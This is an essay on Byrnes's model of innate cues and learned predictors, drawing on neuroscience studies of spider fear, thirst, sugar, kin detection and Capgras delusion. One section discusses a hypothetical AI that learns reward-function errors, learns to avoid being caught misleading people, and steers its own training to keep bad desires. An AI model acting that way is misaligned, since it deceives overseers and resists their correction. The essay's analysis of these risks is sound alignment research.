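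Suppose a boy has no reaction to the concept "spider" yet, so *w* is 0. A spider runs across the floor and he looks at it. The concept is fully active (*z* = 1), the detector fires (*y* = 1) and the gate is open (*a* = 1). If η is 0.5, each spider halves the remaining error, so his prediction is 0 at the first spider, 0.5 at the second, 0.75 at the third and 0.875 at the fourth. Soon the word "spider" makes him nervous because it activates the same concept.

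The gate matters if he is daydreaming about a singer when the first spider appears. With *a* = 1, the connection from "singer" would jump to 0.5 and he would feel alarmed the next time he thought of her, but with *a* = 0 he learns nothing about her. In an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes used a similar example and proposed that the brain has two safeguards: the predictor learns only while the boy is attending to what he sees, and the spider triggers a reflex that pulls his attention away from the daydream. Byrnes replaced the example in 2026 because he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly, but he still thinks the brain solves a real problem this way.

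Attention doesn't isolate the spider completely. When a reader asked whether a spider landing on an old exercise bike would make people afraid of exercise bikes, Byrnes accepted that it would, very slightly. If "bike" is active at 0.2 while "spider" is active at 1, the first encounter gives the bike a connection of only 0.1. He expects a reaction this weak to go unnoticed unless spiders keep jumping out of bikes, and probably to fade after a few uneventful encounters with bikes.

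### Defer-to-predictor mode

When someone warns you about a spider behind you, your innate detector has nothing to respond to, but the brainstem can still adopt the learned prediction as its own output and produce real arousal. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode. *Social drives 1* points out that without something like it, you could see a spider, close your eyes and feel better.

The drawback is that nothing corrects a prediction while the brainstem uses it. In this mode *y* equals ŷ, so the error is zero and *w* stays the same. Suppose the woman's predictor gives 0.9 for "my husband loves me", although he stopped caring about her years ago. If no innate cue contradicts the prediction, *y* is also 0.9, and her predictor doesn't change even after a hundred cold evenings. If he then frightens her by shouting, and this sets *y* to 0, her prediction drops to 0.45, and a second such evening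 would lower it to 0.225.

Strictly, the error is zero only while her picture of the situation stays the same. When it changes, the new prediction becomes the target that the previous one is trained toward, much as in temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. This is how people learn to anticipate, but it also spreads mistakes. If a false prediction of 0.9 always follows the sound of her husband's key in the door, the sound itself will come to produce a prediction near 0.9.

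Deferral can sustain a false fear in the same way. Scott Alexander calls this kind of self-confirming expectation a trapped prior, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, explains it with the same mechanism. If the idea of spiders causes strong arousal, encountering thousands of harmless garden spiders may not weaken the fear.

Byrnes thinks the brainstem can sometimes break the loop. His example comes from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly wasn't, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. Byrnes guesses that an innate circuit eventually stops the body from burning energy on a danger that never arrives, and that this override retrains the predictor. He admits that this is speculation piled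 on speculation. If he is right, false reassurance may last longer than false fear, because feeling safe uses little energy and an innate circuit is therefore less likely to cut it short.

### Goslings and strangers

Byrnes also sketches how predictors might produce two familiar behaviours, as practice in using the model rather than as settled explanations.

Goslings follow whatever they imprint on between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. In the sketch, a crude innate detector fires at anything roughly mother-like during those hours, and a predictor learns what that object looks like. The learning rate then drops to zero permanently, so a fake mother that appears later can't retrain the predictor, but neither can the real mother if the gosling has already imprinted on a boot.

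One reader pointed out that the gosling would still need to learn its mother's voice and smell, and that freezing the predictor brings back the problem of changing concepts. Byrnes agreed that this was possible but wasn't sure it was a serious problem, since brains are less prone than artificial networks to losing old knowledge when they learn something new. He also suggested that an older goose might rely on a different mechanism, such as a preference for very familiar geese.

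The second sketch concerns young children who are frightened of unfamiliar adults. Innate detectors signal that an adult is near, and the brainstem responds with fear unless the predictors indicate safety or affection. When a child first meets his aunt, he has no expectation of her, so he gets scared, and his predictor learns to predict fear. On her next visit he is scared from the start, but she stays for hours and brings a new toy. Nothing bad happens, other predictors respond to the toy, and the brainstem eventually stops responding with fear. His predictor learns from this too, so he is calm on her third visit.

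The child's learned concept of his aunt can now cancel an innate alarm, but it took a long, harmless visit to make that possible. He couldn't have cancelled the alarm by deciding that she was nice. This is an improvement on a signal that any comforting thought can change, but it gives less protection against a swindler, who can also bring a toy and behave harmlessly for an afternoon. After that, the child's own prediction of safety suppresses the alarm.

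### From your own feelings to other people's

Being loved depends on what someone else feels. Byrnes suggests that the brain detects other people's feelings through "transient empathetic simulation", in which a concept that a person learned from her own feelings becomes active for a fraction of a second while she thinks about someone else.

For example, a girl might form a concept of pleasure from her own bodily sensations. A predictor would learn to associate this concept with the brainstem's pleasure signal, but only while she is attending to her own body. She would also notice that she smiles when she is pleased, so her world model would link smiling to pleasure.

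Then her friend Zoe walks up and smiles. Zoe's face and voice trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which briefly turns the girl's attention away from her own body. Her feeling concepts no longer have to match what she feels, so Zoe's smile can activate "pleasure", and the predictor responds. Because the reflex is active, the brainstem treats that response as information about Zoe. The learning gate is closed (*a* = 0), so the predictor doesn't learn to ignore smiles just because the girl herself felt nothing.

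That information feeds the sympathy drive described earlier, which works in reverse for enemies. The effect is stronger if meeting Zoe causes more arousal, so a boss's reaction can matter more than a neighbour's even if you like them equally.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. The reflex fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. Many of the rewards therefore come when someone is pleased with you in particular. If this is right, "I am loved" could acquire its value without an innate detector for love.

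He trusts this part of the theory least, and calls the specific circuits for compassion, spite and the wish to be liked or feared speculative and "oversimplified at best". He is confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors, and feels fairly good about the attention gates and empathetic simulation.

### Why the gate has to close

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a world model should represent "I am being hugged" and "he is being hugged" with similar patterns. A readout that has learned to value the first will then give some value to the second. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes replied that the brain would soon unlearn this transfer of value. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but will stop expecting this after tasting feta.

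The learning rule shows how fast the spillover would disappear. Suppose a baby's predictor adds up contributions from two concepts, "hug" and "me". Both are active when someone hugs the baby, and the innate response is 1. With η = 0.5, one hug raises both connections from 0 to 0.5. When the baby sees someone else get a hug, only "hug" is active, so the prediction is 0.5, but the innate response is 0. If the baby learns from this, the "hug" connection falls to 0.25. The baby's next hug raises it only to 0.375. Each round of seeing a hug and then getting one shrinks the spillover by a quarter, so after ten rounds it is about 0.03. If the gate closes whenever the baby watches other people, the spillover stays at 0.5.

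A reader objected that other people's happiness usually does predict good things for oneself, so the baby might go on finding it rewarding. Byrnes doubted that this could sustain kindness for a lifetime. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. He would expect a habit of kindness to lapse just as easily once it no longer benefited the person.

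### False cues and missing cues

A predictor can do better than the detector that trains it. Suppose the spider detector fires at nine spiders in ten and at one leaf in a hundred, and that *y* = 0 whenever it doesn't fire. With a small learning rate, the prediction will settle near 0.9 for spiders and 0.01 for leaves. A person who recognises a motionless spider will then react to it even if the detector missed it.

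Averaging doesn't remove errors that occur every time. Garden spiders set off the detector as reliably as venomous ones do, so the predictor learns to respond to them too. The woman's recording of smiling faces would also train her predictor. If it sets off her innate response to company every evening, her prediction for "the recording" will rise from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, as the boy's did for spiders. After that, the thought of going home to it will comfort her before she has switched it on, whereas a fixed detector would have responded only while the recording was playing.

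Her knowledge does limit the damage. She represents the recording and her friends with different concepts, so most of the false training attaches to her concept of the recording. If she couldn't tell a fake from a friend, as with a convincing swindler, it would attach to her concept of friendship.

A lack of cues causes a different problem, because the closed gate that protects the connection from bad updates also stops it from adjusting when the concept's direction changes. In the earlier example, a 30-degree turn left the signal with 87% of its strength. One meeting with a real friend, at η = 0.5, would halve that loss and bring the signal back to 93%. Occasional contact could therefore correct for slow drift, but during long isolation the drift would go uncorrected.

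One reader concluded from this that someone who saw no human face for months, even in photographs, might stop reacting to other people's pain and become a psychopath. Byrnes didn't think his theory firmly predicts that, because drift may be much slower. Adults can still understand memories from decades ago, which suggests to him that concepts stay basically stable after early childhood. He had the impression that isolation "messes people up" but hadn't looked into the research.

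### Detaching the reaction from the thought

The same reader imagined the brain as an optimiser that suffers whenever it thinks "she feels pain". Such a brain could stop the suffering by detaching that thought from the reaction, or by never forming the thought.

Byrnes's design makes detachment difficult. The gate is closed while the person thinks about someone else, so the unpleasantness of the thought can't weaken the connection. Whenever she attends to her own pain, the innate signal retrains the connection.

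Byrnes thinks the brain can't unlearn the idea of the future to avoid foreseeing a friend's pain. The world model learns by predicting what will happen, and reward doesn't determine its contents. For the same reason, people can't forget a piece of mathematics just because they would be happier without it. The reader who asked why the brain doesn't unlearn the idea had a different explanation, that useful knowledge brings more reward than it takes away.

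But people can avoid thinking about what distresses them. Byrnes agrees that they burn out and leave jobs with traumatised clients, or stop seeing a friend who is always miserable. So his design protects the connection *w* from wishful thinking much better than it protects the concept's activity *z*. The overseer who dehumanised an enslaved man could lower *z* without changing *w*.

### Doubts about the neuroscience

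Byrnes has not located these circuits in the brain. He guesses that the social attention reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus, and he suggests finding an innate face detector, tracing its outputs and studying each target. Until someone does this, much of the case for the theory is that it explains everyday experience and solves a problem that evolution must have solved somehow.

Animal experiments don't yet settle the matter. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it, which looks like the compassion circuit at work. Byrnes concedes a simpler explanation, which is that happy rats may squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding. In that case the rats would be responding to a cue, without simulating anyone's feelings.

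Some readers questioned whether the brain needs his mechanisms. One sketched how genes could build a few ready-made predictors into a network that otherwise learns from scratch. Another thought children could learn to fear strangers without a dedicated circuit, because physical objects soon become predictable to an infant but people don't, and anything unpredictable might cause unease.

A third reader suggested that people have innate responses to subtle facial expressions, including ones too brief to notice consciously. Such responses would remove much of the need for empathetic simulation. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argued that if these expressions triggered important innate reactions many times a day, people would learn to notice the expressions, as they notice a poke or a foul smell. His first point is stronger, but it shows only that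 faces aren't essential, since voices could also carry innate cues.

### Correcting an AI's desires too much or too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* applies these ideas to a future AI that learns as a brain does. One process updates its beliefs about the world, and another, which Byrnes calls sculpting, adjusts its desires to match its reward function. If sculpting continues indefinitely, the AI's desires will come to fit the errors in the reward function too. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to get that approval.

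Stopping the process early leaves the AI with desires attached to whatever concepts it had at the time, such as "human flourishing". Byrnes expects such concepts to lead to strange answers once new technology creates situations unlike any the AI has learned from. Knowing when to stop is also hard, because the AI may learn a bad desire before a good one. "Don't get caught misleading people" is probably easier to learn than "don't mislead people", because people are visibly annoyed only when they find out they were misled.

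Human compassion suggests a more selective approach. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers him a series of secret deals. On the first day, he can press a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, the button destroys a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He would press it on the first day but not on the tenth. An AI whose rewards depended only on its visible behaviour might learn from small undetected offences that larger ones would also be rewarded.

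Byrnes attributes the difference partly to when the predictors learn. Thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad to him because his predictors learned about suffering from people who were physically present. They don't update when nobody is there, so repeatedly profiting from secret offences against absent victims wouldn't train the feeling away.

One commenter thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. Byrnes said he cites compassion only to show that such a mechanism is possible, not how common it is. Another commenter raised a harder problem for the design, which is that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw little wrong with it. The slaves had human faces and voices, so a lack of cues can't explain the indifference. Byrnes's later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses a similar danger, that an AI with such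 drives might end up with the wrong "moral circle".

An agent with enough foresight can also choose which cues train it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them, and the woman could avoid playing the recording for the same reason. But an AI with bad desires could use this strategy to keep them.

A person who wonders whether some strange future counts as flourishing can also imagine living in it and see how she feels. An AI that has learned the concept but lacks the innate reactions can't check it this way. The commenter who raised slavery replied that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions they acquired from human writing and later training. Byrnes agrees that today's models are basically fine in this respect, but he credits their imitation of people and expects more powerful systems to depend on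 it less.

He offers no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison". Another reader noted that an AI could have both problems at once, although the words "over" and "under" suggest a happy medium. The woman could also have both if she played the recording every evening and saw nobody, because her predictor would keep learning from a false cue with no real friend to correct it.

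## How bodies and brains check one source of value against another

Bodies often have a second sensor that can correct the first, unlike the woman alone with her recording, who has nothing to correct her predictor. For instance, the tongue detects sweetness at once, and the gut later detects whether sugar has arrived.

In eating and drinking, the brain compares one cue with another, so these cases can show whether a later sensor corrects an earlier one, but not what happens when a cue conflicts with a concept. Two human cases come closer to showing that. People who grow up with stepsiblings know that they aren't related to them, and some brain-damaged or mentally ill patients recognise a parent's face but lack the usual bodily response to it.

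### Sugar on the tongue and in the gut

Artificial sweeteners taste sweet because they activate the same taste receptor as sugar. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice that could not taste sweetness. These mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water within about ten minutes, according to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*. They never came to prefer water with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, although normal mice did. Sugar also raised dopamine in the reward system of the mice that could not taste sweetness, so something other than sweetness must trigger the reward.

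Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, compared the two sensors. They gave nine normal mice a bottle of glucose and a bottle of the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations that mice find equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at a similar rate. Their preference changed within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness made the same switch.

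The gut sends this signal to the brainstem along the vagus nerve. Tan and colleagues found about 200 vagal neurons that responded to glucose in the intestine, and fewer than 1% of them also responded to the sweetener. In six other mice, the researchers silenced the brainstem neurons that sugar activates. These mice still chose either sweet drink over water, but they drank as much sweetener as glucose even after long exposure to both. Sweetness therefore attracts mice without the gut signal, but they need that signal to learn to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

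The sweetener keeps its pleasant taste while the mouse is drinking it. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* reports that taste-sensitive neurons in the brainstem responded about as strongly when mice licked sucralose as when they licked glucose. Sucralose had no such effect when the researchers put it straight into the stomach. The gut corrects the taste signal later, as the mouse learns which bottle to choose.

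The gut can also create a preference on its own. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that couldn't taste sweetness received sugar on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days, and later chose the sugar side 70% to 79% of the time. The gut and the tongue seem to add to a drink's value separately, so a mouse offered only sweetener and water still has a reason to choose the sweetener.

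The gut sensor also detects a cue, and chemists can fake it. Tan and colleagues gave mice a modified form of glucose that the body can't use for energy, and the mice came to prefer it to the sweetener, just as they had preferred real glucose. Fructose contains energy, but it did not activate the glucose-sensing neurons or create a preference. These results suggest that the gut detects particular molecules, whereas De Araujo and colleagues had attributed the preference for sugar to its calories. *Dietary sugars* cites another experiment in which mice without sweet taste learned to prefer glucose but not fructose.

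Experimenters can also trigger the sensor directly. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced the preference to a type of cell in the gut lining. When they activated these cells artificially, mice drank the sweetener as if it were sugar. A mouse can't do this to itself and is unlikely to come across modified glucose, so the check works well for mice.

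This check works less well for people. Tan and colleagues note that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100. The gut can confirm that a sweet food contains sugar, but that doesn't show whether the eater needs more.

Some of the biology is still in dispute. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even after surgeons cut the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm, so the signal may have another route. The evidence also comes mostly from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* says this evidence doesn't establish how children choose their food.

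### Water in the mouth, the gut and the blood

A drink begins to quench thirst almost as soon as it touches the lips, but takes ten minutes or more to change how hydrated the body is (UCSF, *Had Enough Water*, 2019). An animal that waited for its blood to change before it stopped drinking would drink far too much. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports that neurons which cause thirst respond to a drink before the body has absorbed it.

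This early response can be wrong, because salt water triggers it too. Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, recorded thirst neurons while dehydrated mice drank either water or salt water about twice as concentrated as body fluids. Both drinks quietened the neurons as soon as the mice began to drink. The neurons stayed quiet after each bout of water, but their activity soon returned to its earlier level after each bout of salt water.

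To test whether the gut was responsible, the researchers put fluids straight into the stomachs of four mice. Water quietened the thirst neurons after about 105 seconds, and strong salt water made them more active. Both effects were complete before the researchers could detect any change in blood concentration.

They then put salt into the stomachs of dehydrated mice and let them drink pure water, so that the mouth detected water while the gut detected salt. The thirst neurons became less active while the mice drank and more active again when they stopped, just as they had with salt water. An equal dose of salt injected outside the gut did not have this effect. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the gut determines whether the mouth's effect is "transient or durable".

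As with sugar, the later sensor can act alone. When dehydrated mice received water through a tube into the stomach, they stopped wanting to drink, although no water had passed through their mouths. This effect disappeared when the researchers used light to switch the thirst neurons back on.

Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but absorbs no water. Sham drinking quietened the thirst neurons for tens of minutes, and the size of the effect depended on how much the animal had drunk. The water had to pass through the mouth, since licking or swallowing alone did not have this lasting effect. These results complicate the idea that the mouth's signal needs confirmation, because without it the effect should have worn off quickly.

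These results can be reconciled if a conflicting signal from the gut cancels the mouth's signal but the absence of a gut signal does not. Salt in the gut conflicts with the mouth's signal, and thirst returns soon after the animal stops drinking. After sham drinking, the gut receives neither water nor salt, so nothing cancels the mouth's signal. Liu and colleagues found that the signal weakened when animals sham-drank repeatedly, so experience eventually corrects it. They conclude that the feeling of quenched thirst is a learned prediction of the body's future state.

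The mouth's signal is therefore like one of Byrnes's predictors, except that its training signal comes from a source closer to what the animal needs. Hunger may involve similar predictions. Earlier work from the same laboratory found that hunger neurons in mice shut off at the sight and smell of food, before the animals ate (described in the Kavli Foundation's *New Understanding of Thirst Emerges from Brain Study*).

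Thirst has a great advantage over the wish to be loved because the neurons that Zimmerman and colleagues recorded also monitor the blood directly, and the blood's concentration is very close to what matters to a thirsty animal. Signals from the mouth can be wrong for some minutes, and those from the gut for perhaps a little longer, but an animal that drinks salt water all day will end the day thirsty. If the woman's sense of company works like thirst, her recording is closer to sham drinking than to salt water. No help or visit from a friend follows the recording, but it doesn't contradict the feeling of company, so she might need many such evenings before the feeling weakened.

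### Two signs of a sibling

Kinship is more like love, because no sense organ detects genes. People who help their siblings and avoid having children with them must rely on other cues. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain uses two. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is then very probably your sibling. Younger siblings can't have seen this with older ones, so they must rely on the other cue, how many years they lived with someone while growing up.

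Lieberman and colleagues asked more than 600 people about their families. They measured helping by how many favours people had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they were to donate a kidney. They also measured disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling and moral opposition to incest between siblings in other families. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the number of years the siblings had lived together.

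| Measure | No newborn cue | Newborn cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

When the newborn cue was present, people helped their siblings a lot however long they had lived with them. Living together mattered only when the cue was missing, and it took roughly 14 to 18 years to produce the same level of helping and aversion as the cue.

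So if the cues disagree, the system follows the newborn cue. Suppose a girl sees her mother nurse a baby brother who goes to live with his father a year later. On this account, she will feel almost as sisterly toward him as if he had stayed. The system uses the newborn cue, which is more reliable, when it is available, and otherwise counts the years the children lived together. It doesn't average the two cues or require them to agree, so the years serve as a substitute for the newborn cue and not as a check on it.

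One weakness of the study is that Lieberman and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they remembered seeing their mother with the baby. They counted the cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother, so the measure includes a belief. They reply that the two conditions together predicted helping better than either did separately.

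Later results are mixed. Lieberman and colleagues had found that moral opposition to incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found nearly the reverse, though in a small sample. Lieberman and colleagues had also argued that the total number of years predicts people's feelings better than the age at which they began living together. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) supports the newborn cue but suggests that early childhood matters most, because among men without that cue, aversion was stronger in those within about three years of their sister's age.

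### Knowing that a stepbrother is not a brother

Stepsiblings and adoptive siblings allow a comparison between a cue and a concept. Someone who has lived with a stepbrother since she was two has strong cues that he is her brother, but knows he isn't a blood relative. If her feelings followed what she knows, it shouldn't matter how long they had lived together.

In the study by Lieberman and colleagues, years of living together did seem to matter. Among 22 pairs in which a person had an older step- or adoptive sibling, the correlation between those years and helping was 0.38. Among 16 pairs in which the person was male and the sibling female, the correlation with disgust was 0.47. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that such cues prevail when they conflict with belief.

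That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The samples are tiny, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the probabilities of getting such correlations by chance to about 8% and 6%, above the usual limit of 5%. People may also do more favours for someone they have known longer, whether or not he feels like a brother.

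A larger comparison covered younger siblings of all kinds. The researchers estimated the effect of belief with years together held fixed, and the effect of years together with belief held fixed. Years together affected both disgust and moral opposition, while belief had no detectable effect on either. For helping, however, belief had a clear effect (a partial correlation of 0.29) and years together had a weak one (0.12).

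Lieberman and colleagues propose that a single internal estimate of kinship drives both helping and sexual aversion. If believing that someone is a relative changed that estimate, it should affect both. Since it seems to affect only helping, the belief probably acts by a separate route, such as a conscious decision about what one owes a relative. Sexual disgust therefore looks like a value signal that depends on cues and is partly insulated from what the person knows, unlike the decision to help.

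Some older evidence supports the same conclusion. Lieberman and colleagues cite studies of unrelated children who grew up in the same crèche, or in the same home as the person they were expected to marry. They were less likely to marry each other, and those who did had fewer children and more divorces and affairs. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* mentions such data from Taiwan and the Middle East, where custom encouraged the matches. The couples knew they weren't siblings, and their families wanted them to marry, but neither fact seems to have removed the aversion. Divorces and small families are only indirect signs of a lack of desire, though, and an arranged marriage can fail for many other reasons.

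This kind of cue is also hard to fake, because an adult can't go back and acquire fifteen years of shared childhood. A swindler who wanted to pass as a woman's brother would have to change her beliefs instead, and she might well lend him money as a result.

### A familiar face without the usual response

When most people see someone they know, their sweat glands become slightly more active, which electrodes on the fingers can detect as a rise in skin conductance. The response peaks one to five seconds after the face appears. It is learned, since nobody is born with a detector for their father's face, but it acts like a cue in that people can't produce or remove it by reasoning. When a woman sees her father, the response normally agrees with her conscious judgement that it is him.

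In Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He was alert and intelligent and had no trouble recognising faces. He said of his father, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't." Yet he readily accepted both parents when he spoke to them by telephone.

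Hirstein and Ramachandran suspected that the accident had cut the connection between face recognition and emotion. On three occasions, they showed DS photographs of his family and of famous people, mixed with photographs of strangers. They also tested six students with photographs of familiar people and strangers. The table gives the average skin response in microsiemens, a unit of conductance.

| Person | Familiar faces | Strangers |
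| --- | --- | --- |
| DS, session 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DS, session 2 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DS, session 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Students (range) | 0.19 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.27 |

All six students responded more to familiar faces, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. DS showed no significant difference in any session, though in his first session he responded somewhat more to familiar faces. Each session included only three to seven familiar photographs, so the test could have missed a real difference.

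Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, found the same pattern in five other patients. Five psychiatric patients without the delusion and five healthy people had stronger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. Ellis and Lewis (2001) add that the Capgras patients responded normally to a loud tone, so their skin responses had not failed in general.

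The delusion may cause the missing response, since someone who thinks he is looking at a stranger will respond as he would to a stranger. That explanation doesn't fit DS very well, because the familiar faces he was shown included famous people such as Bill Clinton, whom he recognised and didn't consider an impostor. But the analysis combined the famous faces with his family's, so it is hard to be sure.

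If the missing response comes first, the patient has to reconcile a face that matches his father's in every detail with the absence of the feeling that should come with it. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that this conflict is why the delusion usually concerns close relatives. People don't usually expect to feel warmth on seeing the postman, so its absence needs no explanation. Ellis and Lewis quote an earlier proposal that such patients adopt "some sort of rationalization strategy" and decide that the person is an impostor, a dummy or a robot.

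DS concluded that the man was a double, which explained why he looked like DS's father but felt like a stranger. When the researchers asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS was puzzled too, and suggested that his father might have hired the man to look after him and pay his bills. Ellis and Lewis mention a British teacher who came to believe, after a car crash, that his wife had died in it and that an impostor was living with him. The teacher sued the other driver for the distress this caused him and won.

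The missing response probably isn't enough to cause a delusion, because a person could instead conclude, "I know that is my father, but I no longer feel the warmth." *What is Capgras delusion?* proposes that the weak response only prompts the idea of an impostor, which becomes a belief if the patient's ability to evaluate hypotheses is also impaired. Hirstein and Ramachandran likewise suspect a second injury, perhaps in the right frontal part of the brain, and a scan of DS did show frontal damage on both sides. The theory is based on few patients, because the condition is rare and most reports describe a single case.

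A mismatch between a cue and a concept is therefore useful only if something can work out which of them is wrong. In a healthy person, the same reasoning that forms the concept has to do this, and DS's case shows how badly it can go wrong. He didn't want his parents to be impostors, so this wasn't motivated reasoning, but he resolved the conflict by changing his belief rather than discounting the faulty response. Similarly, a woman who felt nothing around her loving husband because she was depressed might conclude that he had stopped loving her.

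Prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces, produces the opposite mismatch. Some people with it can't tell photographs of friends from photographs of strangers, but their skin still responds more to the friends. The bodily response is correct, but it evidently doesn't supply the missing concept. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* describes the standard account of Capgras delusion as a kind of "inverse prosopagnosia".

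DS's father once tried to correct the belief directly. He walked into his son's room and announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor who had been living there away to China. For a while this seemed to help. DS told the researchers that his father had brought him in that day, and that the other man, who looked very similar, had gone back to China. But the father said privately that his son had accepted him only intellectually, and a week later DS was saying that the impostor had returned.

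## Rules for combining cues and concepts

When DS's bodily response to his father conflicted with what he saw, he trusted the response, which was faulty. Any value signal that uses both a cue and a concept needs a rule for combining the two readings into one level, including when they disagree. Such a rule looks promising in the woman's case, because the recording and the rehearsal each raise only one of her readings.

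### Five rules for one evening

Let *C* be 1 if the cue fires and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be her degree of belief that she is loved. Her signal could combine them in at least five ways:

- The minimum rule requires both, so the signal is 10 × min(*C*, *B*).
- The maximum rule accepts either, so the signal is 10 × max(*C*, *B*).
- The average rule gives 10 × (*C* + *B*)/2.
- Under a veto, one reading sets the level and the other can cancel it. Here the cue sets the level, and a belief below 0.5 cancels it.
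- The investigation rule gives the average if the two readings are within 0.5 of each other. Otherwise the signal waits until she has found out whether she is loved, then gives 10 or 0.

As before, she can tend the friendship, play the recording or rehearse. She can also play the recording while she rehearses, which takes 2 units of effort, fires the cue and raises her belief to 0.9. The table gives each option's score after subtracting effort.

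| Rule | Friendship | Recording | Rehearsal | Both fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 5 | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| Maximum | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Veto | 5 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| Investigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |

The minimum rule defeats each fake on its own. But the two together score 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7, so the rule protects her only if the joint deception takes more than 4 units of effort. It might take more effort than the two fakes done separately, since it is hard to rehearse reasons for being loved while watching what you know is a screen. It might take less if the smiling faces make the reasons easier to believe. A swindler would supply both the smile and the reasons, so the deception would take her no effort.

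Under the maximum rule, an agent can raise the signal by faking either the cue reading or the concept reading. The rule makes more sense for an unpleasant signal such as fear, which the agent gains by lowering. A woman whose fear follows the higher of the two readings has to lower both before she feels safe.

Under the average rule, the recording scores slightly higher than the friendship. Unequal weights can fix this. If the cue has weight *w* and the belief has weight 1 − *w*, the recording scores 2 + 7*w* and rehearsal scores 8 − 9*w*, so both fall below 5 if *w* is between 0.33 and 0.43. A slightly better recording or a slightly more persuasive line of thought would close this narrow range.

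The veto penalizes single fakes most, but it gives the joint deception 8, more than the minimum rule does. It also requires less of her reasoning, which has to raise her belief only to 0.5. If investigating is free and always gives the right answer, the investigation rule treats each single fake exactly as a signal that tracked the truth would. The joint deception never triggers an investigation, because the cue and the concept agree.

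### How often both checks fail

The joint deception scores more than the friendship under every rule, so a great deal depends on how hard it is to fool two checks at once. Suppose that a randomly chosen fake fools each check 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 1% of fakes fool both. If the errors have correlation ρ, the share is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9,

which is 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. Errors could easily correlate in one person. Loneliness, for instance, might make the woman respond more strongly to a smile and also make her less critical of her own reasoning.

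Requiring both checks to pass also misses more real affection. If each check detects 90% of real affection and their misses are independent, both accept only 81% of it, so the woman would feel nothing about nearly one true friend in five. Requiring only one check to pass would recognise 99% of true friends but let in 19% of fakes. The stricter rule misses fewer real cases when the checks' misses are correlated. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, both checks accept 85.5% of real cases.

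Researchers have measured such correlations in panels of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarise a panel of *n* judges by its effective size,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from five openly available models had a ρ of 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If new judges are just as correlated with the rest, the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 5.

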